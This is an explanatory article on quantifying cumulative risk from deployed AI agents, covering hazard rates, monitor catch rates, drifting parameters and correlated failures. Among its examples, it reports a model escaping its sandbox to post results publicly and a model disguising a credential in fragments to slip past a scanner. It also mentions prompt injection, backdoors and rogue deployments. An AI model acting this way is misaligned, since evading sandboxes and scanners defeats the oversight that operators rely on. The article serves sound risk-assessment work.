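# How risk estimates for AI agents change during long deployments

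## What goes into a risk estimate for a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a payment service, to act on the world. A person usually states the goal in ordinary language and lets the agent choose the steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do research, write software, control robots and serve customers with much less human oversight or help. Unlike a chatbot giving a single answer, an agent works in a loop, in which it observes its surroundings, decides, acts, and takes in the result before acting again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, defines agents by this loop, which excludes fixed scripts that never revise their behaviour. An agent's actions are hard to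 list in advance because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

An agent that can move money or delete files can do serious harm, so developers try to estimate the risk before deciding whether to deploy it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a deployment risk assessment that covers both whether a model is safe to release and which guardrails the release needs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows a more formal document, the safety case, from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The paper's illustrative version treats risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That limit covers a full year, but the supporting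 tests measure the system as it was before release, so someone has to extrapolate from the test results to the months that follow.

One common guardrail is a monitor, a program (often a second AI model) that reads the agent's activity and can block an action or halt the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews a long run as a whole, where older controls looked at one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The word "monitoring" is often used more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies it to any measurement of a system after release. The narrower sense matters for a risk estimate because only a monitor that can intervene lowers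 the chance that an attempt ends in harm.

### The quantities and their definitions

The estimate has four inputs and two outputs. The values in the table are illustrative and describe an agent that does 100,000 tasks a month.

| Quantity | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity count | Number of tasks or actions in a period in which serious harm is possible | 1,000 a month (1% of tasks) |
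| Attempt rate | Share of opportunities in which an outside attacker or the agent itself tries a harmful action | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attack success rate | Probability that an attempt causes the harm if nothing catches it | 20% |
| Catch rate | Probability that monitoring detects an attempt and stops it in time | 95% |
| Hazard | Expected number of serious harms per unit of time at a given moment | 0.01 a month |
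| Cumulative risk | Probability of at least one serious harm over the whole period | About 11.3% over twelve months |

Whether a task is an opportunity depends on both the request and what the agent can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. A request to tidy up old files is an opportunity if the agent can erase a company's only copy, but not if it can only list the files. A single task may run for days and contain thousands of actions, and OpenAI observes that such persistence gives a model more chances for unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can count opportunities by task or by action, as long as the attempt rate uses the same unit.

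An agent's harmful actions often start with an outsider, but they can also originate with the agent itself. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will read and obey them. A US government request for information, published in the Federal Register (2026), lists three sources of security risk from the models inside agents: adversarial attacks during training or use, backdoors deliberately built into a model, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives, which requires no attacker. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model had instructions to post its results only to a workplace chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and then posted the results to a public code repository, as the written rules of the benchmark it was working on told participants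 to do. An evaluator who counted only hostile outsiders would have recorded no attempt in that test. Outsiders and agents try different things at different rates, so it is often cleaner to compute a hazard for each and add the two.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an independent assessment of agents at work inside AI companies, sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Motive covers whether agents might attempt harmful actions, so it bears on the attempt rate. Opportunity covers whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards, which is closer to the attack success rate and the miss rate (one minus the catch rate) taken together than to an opportunity count. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had what they needed to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That conclusion concerns whether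 a rogue deployment could happen, and a hazard also needs a figure for how often.

The catch rate counts only attempts caught in time, so a fraudulent transfer that the monitor flags the next morning is detected but does not count as caught. The rate is also measured over all attempts, including those in activity the monitor never sees, so it cannot exceed the share of attempts that the monitor sees. That share can differ from the monitor's coverage, which is the share of the agent's activity that it sees. For example, a monitor that reads only payments, a tenth of the activity, could catch 95% of attempts if every attempt involved a payment, but at most 10% if attempts were spread evenly over the activity.

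### The constant case

With these values the arithmetic is short. One per cent of 100,000 tasks gives 1,000 opportunities a month. One in 1,000 of them brings an attempt, so the evaluator expects one attempt a month. The monitor misses 5% of attempts, which leaves 0.05, and 20% of those succeed:

hazard = 1,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.20 = 0.01 serious harms a month.

Over twelve months the expected number of harms is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of at least one harm is slightly lower, because the expected number counts a year with two harms twice and the probability counts it once. To get the probability, divide the year into *n* very short slices, each with a chance of 0.12/*n* of a harm. The chance that every slice passes safely is (1 − 0.12/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−0.12), or 0.887, as the slices shrink. So

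cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−0.12) ≈ 11.3%.

The correction makes little difference when the hazard is low. If the hazard were ten times as high, the expected number would be 1.2, which cannot be a probability, whereas the formula gives a probability of about 70%.

This calculation assumes that the 20% success rate applies to the attempts the monitor misses, which may differ from the rest. Suppose that 20 of every 100 attempts are skilful enough to succeed if undetected, and that the monitor misses five. If those five are a random sample, one will succeed on average. If attempts that are better at causing harm are also better at hiding, all five may be among the skilful 20. The hazard would then be 0.05 a month and the twelve-month risk about 45%, with the same overall success and catch rates.

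The exponential formula also assumes that harms are independent. If they came in pairs, because an attacker who finds a gap uses it twice, the expected number of harms would still be 0.12, but the expected number of separate episodes would be only 0.06, and the chance of at least one harm in the year would drop to about 5.8%. Such clustering lowers the chance of a year with any harm but raises the number of harms expected in such a year.

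Multiplying the monthly hazard by twelve assumes that a hazard built from evaluation-time estimates (values measured before or at deployment) applies unchanged to every later month. This is the assumption that matters most over a long deployment. The result still holds if individual parameters change but the hazard's average over the year equals its starting value, as when opportunities double and the attempt rate halves. There is no general reason to expect changes to cancel out like this. A small change in one parameter can also cause a large change in the hazard. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, the miss rate doubles, and so does the hazard. If this happens halfway through the year, the expected number of harms becomes 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18 and the cumulative risk about 16.5%. Parameters that change in this way are nonstationary, and the calculation must then sum the hazard over the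 months, using each month's own values, instead of multiplying by twelve.

### Three ways for the estimate to be wrong

If the agent causes more harm than the estimate implied, the cause may be sampling error, an estimate that was wrong from the start, or an estimate that was right at first but went out of date. Each cause needs a different fix.

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of tests. If a monitor catches 190 of 200 test attempts, the measured catch rate is 95%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 9%, and the hazard anywhere from 0.006 to 0.018 a month. Uncertainty in this one parameter produces that threefold range, which more tests would narrow. Agents add to the sampling error because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the same agent may produce different results each time it runs the same task,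 so a single run of each test case is itself only a sample.

If tests measure something other than what the agent does in use, running more of them adds confidence in the estimate without correcting it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Results can also change a lot with small changes in method, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes about earlier exercises in an account of joint agent testing by several countries. If two reasonable methods give very different attempt rates, at least one is a poor guide to real use, and perhaps both are. Correcting the estimate requires a different test that is closer to the work the agent will do.

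An estimate can also be sound on the first day and fail later because conditions changed. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw that users might find new applications for a model or new ways of prompting it, and that the developer might update the model after release. In these cases the old test may still be good, and the solution is to run it again.

Some faults in a risk estimate can be classed as either error or ageing. For example, during limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI found failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Any estimate for that model based on those evaluations was therefore wrong from the first day. But the evaluations had arguably aged, since they suited earlier models that gave up when they met an obstacle. The fault counts as error if the estimate is dated from the model's release, and as ageing if it is dated from the design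 of the test.

An early measurement in live use usually shows whether an estimate never applied or has expired. Suppose the operator checks the monitor's 95% catch rate by placing many harmless, known test cases in live traffic. If the monitor catches 85% of them in the first week, the original figure never applied. If it catches 95% in the first week and 85% in the sixth month, the figure expired. An operator who first checks in the sixth month sees 85% either way and cannot tell which repair to make. Participants in NIST's workshops on deployed systems asked whether anyone had established performance baselines to begin with.

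### Four patterns of change

Parameters that go out of date do so in different ways, and the way decides how much the old data can still contribute.

A gradual trend moves a parameter in one direction over many months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025, that their autonomy rose too, and that the growth continued into 2026. A company that follows the same trend will give its agent more work each month and require approval less often, so the agent's opportunity count will rise. Past values remain useful because an evaluator can fit a line to them and extend it, at least for a while.

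A sudden step is a jump in the opportunity count at an identifiable date, which is usually recorded in a change log. For example, when an administrator gives an agent that could only read the accounts permission to make payments, tasks that were harmless the day before become opportunities. Measurements from before the step are little help in estimating the opportunity count after it, however many or recent they are.

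Random wandering has no direction and no single cause. As customers come and go, the share of risky tasks might move from 1.0% to 1.1%, then to 0.95%, with each month starting from where the last one ended. These changes accumulate, unlike noise around a fixed level, which averages out over time. If the share typically moves by a tenth of its value each month, after a year it will typically be about a third above or below where it began. The last measured value may still be the best single forecast, but the range around it has to widen with every month since the measurement.

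Deliberate responses occur when an attacker, or the agent, changes tactics because of the safeguards. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at the moment of use, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. The purpose, stated in the model's comments and reasoning, was to get round the scanner. Such changes follow no schedule, and they do not average out, because they target the weakest part of the defence. A catch rate from tests with fixed attacks describes opponents who have not yet encountered the monitor. Once they have, the safeguard helps cause the change, and the evaluator cannot forecast the catch rate from its past values alone.

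## Writing the estimate with parameters that change over time

The twelve-month risk of 11.3% came from a hazard that stayed at its first-day value. To let conditions change, an evaluator writes each input as a function of time *t*, in months since deployment:

h(t) = n(t) × a(t) × s(t) × m(t)

Here n(t) is the number of opportunities per month, a(t) the attempt rate, s(t) the attack success rate and m(t) the miss rate. All four values must come from the same time. If an operator multiplies this month's workload by a miss rate from before release, the result is not a valid estimate for any actual month.

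As in the constant case, s(t) has to be the success rate among the attempts that the monitor misses. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) similarly splits the hazard of an agent overstepping its limits into the probability that the agent makes an out-of-bounds attempt and the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Their product equals the hazard exactly because both probabilities are conditional on the same history. In one study that Bouke re-expresses in these terms, agents tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another, they tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The attempt rates were close, but an attempt was almost four times as likely to take effect in the first study. Evaluators can rarely make this comparison, because at most 11 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit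 released enough data to separate the two factors. Bouke also warns that the factors influence each other, since an agent's next attempt may depend on what the environment has already blocked.

The cumulative risk follows from the same division into short slices as before, except that each slice now has its own chance of a harm, h(t)d*t*. The chance that every slice passes safely is the product of all the terms 1 − h(t)d*t*, which approaches exp(−∫h(t)dt) as the slices shrink. The integral runs from 0 to T, the end of the period, so

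R(T) = 1 − exp(−∫h(t)dt).

The integral is the area under the hazard curve and equals the expected number of harms. The sum of the monthly hazards approximates this number. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) uses the same formula to estimate the risk of collision when one racing car overtakes another, where the hazard changes within seconds.

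An evaluator must apply the monitor's catch rate to the hazard, not to the probability calculated from it. Without a monitor, the original example has a hazard of 0.2 a month, which gives an expected 2.4 harms a year and a 91% chance of at least one. Multiplying that 91% by the monitor's 5% miss rate gives 4.5%, less than half of the correct 11.3%. This shortcut understates the risk because it counts only one chance for the monitor to fail, when there are about twelve attempts in a year. Shaffer and Voicu (2026) use the shortcut for simplicity in their model of software attacks in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, and acknowledge the understatement. An evaluator who has only a probability P for a period of length *t* can first use their formula, −ln(1 − P)/t, to convert it to a constant hazard, and then multiply that hazard by the miss rate.

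### The example with drifting parameters

Suppose the agent's opportunities grow by 8% a month, the attack success rate by 3% and the miss rate by 6%, while the attempt rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Growth is continuous, so each of these three parameters follows an exponential curve, such as n(t) = 1,000 × exp(0.08t) for opportunities. These growth rates, like the starting values, are illustrative.

| | Deployment | Month 6 | Month 12 | Growth over the year |
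|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities a month | 1,000 | 1,616 | 2,612 | 2.6-fold |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 23.9% | 28.7% | 1.4-fold |
| Miss rate | 5% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 2.1-fold |
| Hazard (harms a month) | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 7.7-fold |
| Expected harms so far | 0 | 0.104 | 0.394 | |
| Cumulative risk | 0% | 9.9% | 32.5% | |

No parameter grows more than 2.6-fold, yet the hazard rises 7.7-fold, because growth rates add when exponentials multiply. The hazard is 0.01 × exp(0.17t), and the expected number of harms over the year is

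0.01 × (exp(2.04) − 1) / 0.17 = 0.394.

That gives a risk of 1 − exp(−0.394), or about 32.5%, nearly three times the original estimate. Almost three quarters of the expected harm falls in the second half of the year, so the operator would learn little about the next six months from six months without harm.

Stopping only one of the trends still leaves a considerable annual risk. The risk is 22.1% if the miss rate stays at 5%, 19.4% if opportunities stay at 1,000 a month, and 26.8% if the attack success rate stays at 20%.

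An evaluator could instead measure time in units of work. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting use cycles or calls to the algorithm, much as analysts of self-driving cars count miles. The example's hazard then starts at 1 in 100,000 per opportunity, and growth in the workload no longer affects it. This is convenient if only the workload changes. However, attackers and monitors mostly change with calendar time, so an evaluator forecasting risk for next March still has to estimate how much work the agent will have done by then.

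### Why yearly averages give the wrong answer

An operator may have only an annual average for each parameter. In the drifting example, these averages are 1,679 opportunities a month, a 24.1% attack success rate and a 7.3% miss rate. Multiplying them together with the attempt rate gives 0.0296 harms a month, or 0.355 a year. The correct figure is 0.394 a year, so this method underestimates the expected harm by about a tenth even though each average is accurate.

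Multiplying the average workload by the average miss rate gives the wrong estimate when the two change together. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities and a 2% miss rate in the first month, then 3,000 opportunities and a 6% miss rate in the second. If every opportunity brought an attempt, the monitor would miss 20 attempts in the first month and 180 in the second, an average of 100 a month. Multiplying the averages gives 2,000 × 4%, or 80, which is too low because most of the opportunities came in the month with the higher miss rate. If the miss rates came in the opposite order, the true average would be 60 and the same product would be too high. In general, the average of a product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is positive when they rise together.

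The gap can be much larger when a single event moves several factors at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) write the expected harm from an agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its reach. They point out that one attack can raise all three by inducing a harmful action, suppressing detection and widening the agent's access. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages. They chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so the result shows that the error can be large but doesn't measure it for any real agent. The arithmetic is the same as in the drifting example, although their factors move together from session to session and the drifting ones do so from month to month.

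The remedy is to multiply the parameters within each period and then add the products. Monthly periods suit parameters that drift slowly. But if attackers strike on the days when the monitor is down, monthly averages will hide the connection, and the operator needs daily figures or a direct count of unmonitored attempts.

### What the formula assumes about independence

The formula for R(T) describes a non-homogeneous Poisson process, a standard model for events whose rate changes over time. Ahmad, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events*, apply it to accidents on US oil pipelines, arguing that a constant rate suits ageing systems badly. They give four conditions:

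- The count starts at zero.
- The numbers of events in separate periods are independent.
- Two events never happen at the same instant.
- The chance of an event in a short interval d*t* is h(t)d*t*.

The number of events in any period then has a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the area under h(t) for that period.

Independence here means that someone who already knows h(t) would not change their forecast for April after learning of a harm in March. The hazard h(t) can still rise or fall steeply, as long as its path does not depend on the harms that occur.

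Copied attacks violate this condition. If a trick works once and its inventor publishes it, others will try it, and the hazard jumps because of the earlier event. The usual model for such bursts is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites evidence that Hawkes models describe the links between data breaches more realistically than Poisson models do.

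When attackers copy harms this agent has already caused, the expected number of harms rises but the chance of at least one does not. Suppose that, in the constant case, each serious harm leads on average to half a further harm through imitation. One original harm then produces an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 in total, and the expected count over the year approaches 0.24 if the copies follow quickly. The chance of at least one harm stays at 11.3%, because nobody can copy a harm that has not happened yet. An evaluator who took 0.24 from incident records and put it into the exponential would overstate that chance as 21.3%. The 11.3% holds only if attackers learn only from harms caused by this agent. In practice they can also copy an attack on another company's agent or refine an attempt that failed, and both raise the chance of the first harm.

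Shared failures are another reason that events may not be independent. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes contagion between firms from common weaknesses, such as a flaw in software that many firms use. For common weaknesses, it suggests a Cox process, in which the hazard is random. Events are independent given the hazard's path, but an observer who does not know the path learns about it from each event. For example, a harm in March suggests that the hazard is high, so the forecast for April should go up.

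The effect is large for a group of agents. If ten companies each run the example agent for a year at the constant hazard, each has an 11.3% risk. If their harms are independent, the chance that at least one company suffers a harm is 1 − 0.887¹⁰, or about 70%. If a single flaw in a shared model determines the outcome for all ten, the chance is only 11.3%, but all ten suffer the harm at once. According to Bouke, when events are dependent, the chance of at least one lies between the chance for one agent and that chance multiplied by the number of agents, capped at 100%. Shaffer and Voicu describe the same problem on a single computer. If fifteen vulnerabilities each have a 2% chance of exploitation and are independent, the chance that at least one is exploited is 26%. If all fifteen are in one web framework and are either all exploited or all left unexploited, the chance is closer to 2%, and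 the independent calculation is about 13 times too high.

Incident records alone may not show whether a cluster of incidents came from copying or from a common cause. In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) simulated attacks that each triggered 0.71 further attacks on average, along with outside shocks representing newly published vulnerabilities. A model that included the shocks estimated this average at 0.69, while one that left them out estimated it at 1.04, high enough for attacks to sustain themselves without outside shocks. With real attack data, refining the list of vulnerabilities nearly halved the estimated degree of contagion. The two explanations require different responses from an agent's operator, because patching a published flaw stops the attacks it causes but does little about attackers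 who copy each other.

The independent model can still be a useful approximation. Weiss and Behl note that collision probabilities at neighbouring moments may be related, yet their Poisson calculation cut the average error by 77% relative to five other methods in 446 simulated overtaking manoeuvres. They could check their estimates against simulated outcomes, which evaluators of rare agent harms lack. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents also provides direct evidence against independence between agents. Seven of the incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents used an improvised shared channel. Attempts, including blocked ones, are far more numerous than harms, so an operator can test them for clustering. If weekly attempt counts vary much more than a Poisson process with the fitted rate would produce, the attempts are not independent.

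### Four forms for change

The formula works for any h(t), so the evaluator has to choose a form for it.

| Form | What the hazard does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant between updates | Keeps its last measured value until the next measurement | Fresh values of every parameter at each update |
| Log-linear trend | Follows exp(γ + ηt), growing or shrinking at a steady rate η | Several precise measurements spread over months |
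| Random walk in the log hazard | Changes each month by a random percentage, with no preferred direction | A series long enough to estimate the typical change |
| Step at an unknown date | Jumps from one level to another | A record of how often jumps happen and how large they are |

Serious harms are too rare for evaluators to fit these forms to them directly. Even in the drifting example, fewer than one is expected per year. Nagaraj and Lee describe the base rates of harmful actions as thin and non-stationary. A practical alternative is to model each parameter separately and multiply the results. Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, do this for equipment with three ageing components. They model each component with its own curve and its own kind of test data, then multiply the three reliabilities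 at each age. One component accounts for most of the unreliability early on, and the other two become bigger concerns later, which a single curve for the whole system would not show.

**Holding parameters constant between updates** is the easiest form to explain and audit, but the estimate lags behind any trend. In the drifting example, the true expected count for the year is 0.394. An operator who measures every parameter perfectly at the start of each month, and holds the values until the next, gets 0.361. Measuring quarterly gives 0.302, and measuring half-yearly gives 0.226. When the hazard is falling, the same lag makes the estimate too high.

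A log-linear trend removes the lag if the growth rate is right, but estimating that rate takes a lot of data. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 200 test attempts at deployment and 14 of 200 six months later. The implied growth is 5.6% a month, close to the 6% in the example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.5% to +18.7%. The interval includes zero, so these two tests can't establish that the monitor is getting worse. Extending the trend another six months magnifies any error in the growth rate.

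The form also fails when a growing parameter reaches its upper limit. A miss rate that starts at 5% and grows by 6% a month would pass 100% after about 50 months. Wilson and colleagues avoid this for one component by letting the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change linearly, which keeps the probability p below one. In this example, the two forms differ little over a single year, with the miss rate reaching 9.8% under linear log-odds and 10.3% under the original form.

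Ahmad and colleagues describe a power law as the other common form for a trend, with a hazard proportional to *t* raised to some power. It suits risks that fade with age. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a power law to the delay between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. At one end of the range they recommend, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of its value on day 1. But time is counted from each vulnerability's publication, so an agent that keeps meeting new ones may face no decline at all. A rising power law is a poor choice for most agents because it sets the hazard to zero at deployment.

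**A random walk in the log hazard** suits an evaluator who expects the hazard to change but cannot predict the direction. Suppose the log hazard starts at its usual value and varies randomly and continuously, with a standard deviation of 0.3 after one month. The median hazard stays at 0.01 a month. After a year, the standard deviation of the log hazard is 0.3 × √12, or 1.04, so the 95% range for the hazard is about 0.0013 to 0.077. The top of that range matches the hazard that the drifting example reaches in month 12.

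The expected number of harms rises even though the median does not. A move of 0.3 upwards takes the hazard from 0.01 to 0.0135, and an equal move downwards takes it to 0.0074, so the average of the two is above 0.01. After *t* months the mean hazard is 0.01 × exp(0.045t), where 0.045 is half the monthly variance. The expected count for twelve months is

0.01 × (exp(0.54) − 1) / 0.045 = 0.159,

compared with 0.12 for a constant hazard. The increase depends on the assumption that the median has no trend. If the evaluator believes instead that the mean has no trend, the median must drift slowly downwards and the expected count stays at 0.12.

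Even a year of exact monthly values would narrow the standard deviation only to between about 0.21 and 0.50, and the expected count to between 0.14 and 0.27. Real measurements also have sampling error. For a miss rate based on 10 misses in 200 tests, this error is about 0.31 on the log scale, as large as the monthly movement, so the measured rate would vary even if the monitor were stable. The evaluator has to subtract this sampling error before estimating the movement. The random-walk form fails when something pulls the hazard back towards a normal level, because its range widens forever. It also badly underestimates sudden jumps and does not predict steady trends.

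**Step at an unknown date.** Suppose a software update could silently disconnect the monitor from about half of the agent's activity. This failure has a 5% chance of happening each month, or 45% over the year, and would cut the catch rate from 95% to 50%, multiplying the hazard by ten. If nobody notices it, the expected count for the year is 0.388, almost the same as in the drifting example. If the operator finds and repairs each failure within a month, the count falls to about 0.17, so most of the extra harm comes from the delay in noticing.

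Data on the size of a step is hard to get before the step happens. Boumezoued and colleagues model a step at the date when defenders begin to respond to an outbreak. They estimated the hazard before that date from real attacks but used scenarios after it, because organisations respond differently. An operator can at least count past outages and permission changes. The most likely mistake is to confuse a step with a trend. An evaluator who fits a growth line to measurements from before and after a single jump will forecast further rises that don't happen. Evaluators can also miss a continuing trend by assuming that it was a single jump and is now over.

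### Averaging over an uncertain hazard

With a random walk or a step at an unknown date, the evaluator knows only how likely different values of the year's expected count are. The correct method is to calculate the risk for each possible path of the hazard and then average the risks, which gives about 14.2% for the random walk. Putting the mean expected count into the exponential formula instead gives 1 − exp(−0.159), or 14.7%. Wilson and colleagues also calculate reliability for each plausible set of parameters and average the results, rather than using a single best value.

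The average risk is lower than the risk calculated from the average count because the exponential formula flattens as the count rises. If a year is equally likely to have an expected count of zero or one harm, the mean count is 0.5, for which the formula gives a risk of 39.3%. But the risk is zero in half the cases and 63.2% in the other half, which averages 31.6%. The bad years contain many of the second and third harms, which add to the count without making a first harm more likely.

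The gap between the overall risk and the risk calculated from the mean count grows with the spread of possible counts. In the step example, the monitor keeps working all year with probability 55%, and the risk of at least one harm is then 11.3%. In the remaining cases the risk averages about 49%. The overall risk is 28.1%, whereas the mean count of 0.388 would give 32.2%. The drifting trend has nearly the same expected count as the step, but their risks differ by more than four percentage points. An evaluator should report the expected count beside the probability, because when expected counts are nearly equal, a lower probability means more harms on average in the years that have any.

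Averaging can also make a hazard seem to fall when it does not. Suppose half of a company's agents have a hazard of 0.10 a month and the other half have a hazard of 0.01, and the company withdraws any agent that causes a serious harm. The average hazard starts at 0.055. After a year most of the risky agents are gone, and the average among those left is 0.033, although no agent has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same problem for failures during long tasks. Other researchers had taken success rates across tasks of different lengths as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. The paper argues that such data cannot separate a falling hazard from differences between tasks, and proposes repeated runs instead. An operator with a falling incident rate should check whether the rate fell for the same agents doing the same kind of work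 before writing a downward trend into h(t).

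## Tracking how many risky tasks the agent is given

The drifting example assumed that opportunities grow by 8% a month. An operator can count them instead, because the agent's logs can record every task and action. But two people can get very different counts from the same log if they use different units or disagree about what is risky.

### Choosing a unit

An operator can count tasks, single actions or hours of work, and the choice of unit can greatly change the total. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four user prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers volunteered, held over 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls (single uses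 of a tool) by September 2026, or roughly nine calls per prompt. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an earlier analysis of the collection covered 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 calls, or about 59 calls a session.

Longer tasks can raise the opportunity count even if the number of tasks stays flat. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a month, each with ten actions, and 0.1% of actions are risky. Then 1,000 of its million actions are risky. If users start giving it tasks of 40 actions each, 100,000 tasks will contain 4,000 risky actions.

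Counting risky tasks captures most of this rise at first. If risky actions occur at random, increasing the number of actions per task from 10 to 40 raises the share of tasks with at least one risky action from 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%. But the count cannot exceed the total number of tasks, which is 100,000. With 1,000 actions per task, the number of risky tasks would be about 64 times its starting value, while the number of risky actions would be 100 times its starting value.

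If an agent takes four times as many risky actions, the number of attempts may or may not quadruple too, depending on where the attempts come from. An attacker who plants instructions in web pages gets a chance each time the agent reads one of those pages, so attempts should grow with the amount of outside text the agent reads. If the attacker can only write to the agent once, at the start of a job, 30 further actions may add few attempts. The agent's own attempts may depend on how often it meets an obstacle. The best unit is the one whose attempt rate stays steadiest as tasks get longer. An operator who doesn't know which unit to use can compute the hazard in both units.

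Hours are usually the worst measure of how many risky tasks an agent is given. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that more capable models may finish the same work sooner and that helper agents can work in parallel, so more actions can fit into less time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

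### Deciding which actions are risky

Counting risky tasks requires a written threshold for serious harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a local file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An operator could use a similar scale and count an action as an opportunity for serious harm if its worst plausible outcome, given the agent's current access, scores 7 or more.

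The type of tool an agent uses is too crude a test of whether a task is risky. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. But many action tools only edit files, and a perception tool can expose medical records. In Anthropic's autonomy study, which sampled nearly a million tool calls, retrieving patient records was among the higher-risk activities, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Risk also depends on the destination, since uploading code to a team's private repository is routine but uploading the same code to a public one leaks it.

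Operators will usually need a model to label so many actions, and its mistakes can distort the count. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 tasks are risky, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 + 990 = 1,890 tasks, nearly twice the true number. If the number of risky tasks then doubles to 2,000, the flagged total rises to 2,780, an increase of only 47%. An operator who has checked a labelled sample by hand can correct for this:

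true count = (flagged − f × total) / (d − f),

where d is the share of risky tasks that the classifier finds and f the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags. With these numbers the formula recovers 1,000 and 2,000. Errors of this size are realistic. When people checked the labels in Stein's study, they agreed with the model on 81% of tools for the three-way division, and on 72% of servers for whether the tools were general-purpose.

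Actions that a person must approve still count as opportunities, because approval is a form of monitoring and its effect belongs in the catch rate. If an operator left these actions out, opportunities would seem to jump whenever a user switched off approval prompts, even though the agent could do nothing new. Approval can also be a weak check. Anthropic had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts and start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

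### Recounting when permissions or tools change

The agent's risky tasks should be recounted whenever it gets a new tool, login or data source. Chetan Arora, a software specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that an agent's scope can expand gradually without anyone reassessing whether its powers still suit its original task. Each addition may look minor on its own, so the recount should be a required step in granting access.

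The operator can count the tasks in last month's log that would have been opportunities under the new permissions. Suppose the log contains 1,000 opportunities and another 3,000 invoices that the agent could only read. If the agent now gets permission to pay those invoices, the count rises to 4,000. The true figure will probably be higher, because the log leaves out payments that people will request only once the agent can make them.

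General-purpose tools make such changes harder to notice. An agent with a web browser can move from reading news to operating a bank account without its list of tools changing. Stein found that general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. If an agent has such tools, its first visit to a new kind of website or system should also prompt a recount.

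### What studies have measured about agent use

Stein's study is also the source of the widely repeated figure that the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the same 16 months. The study covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

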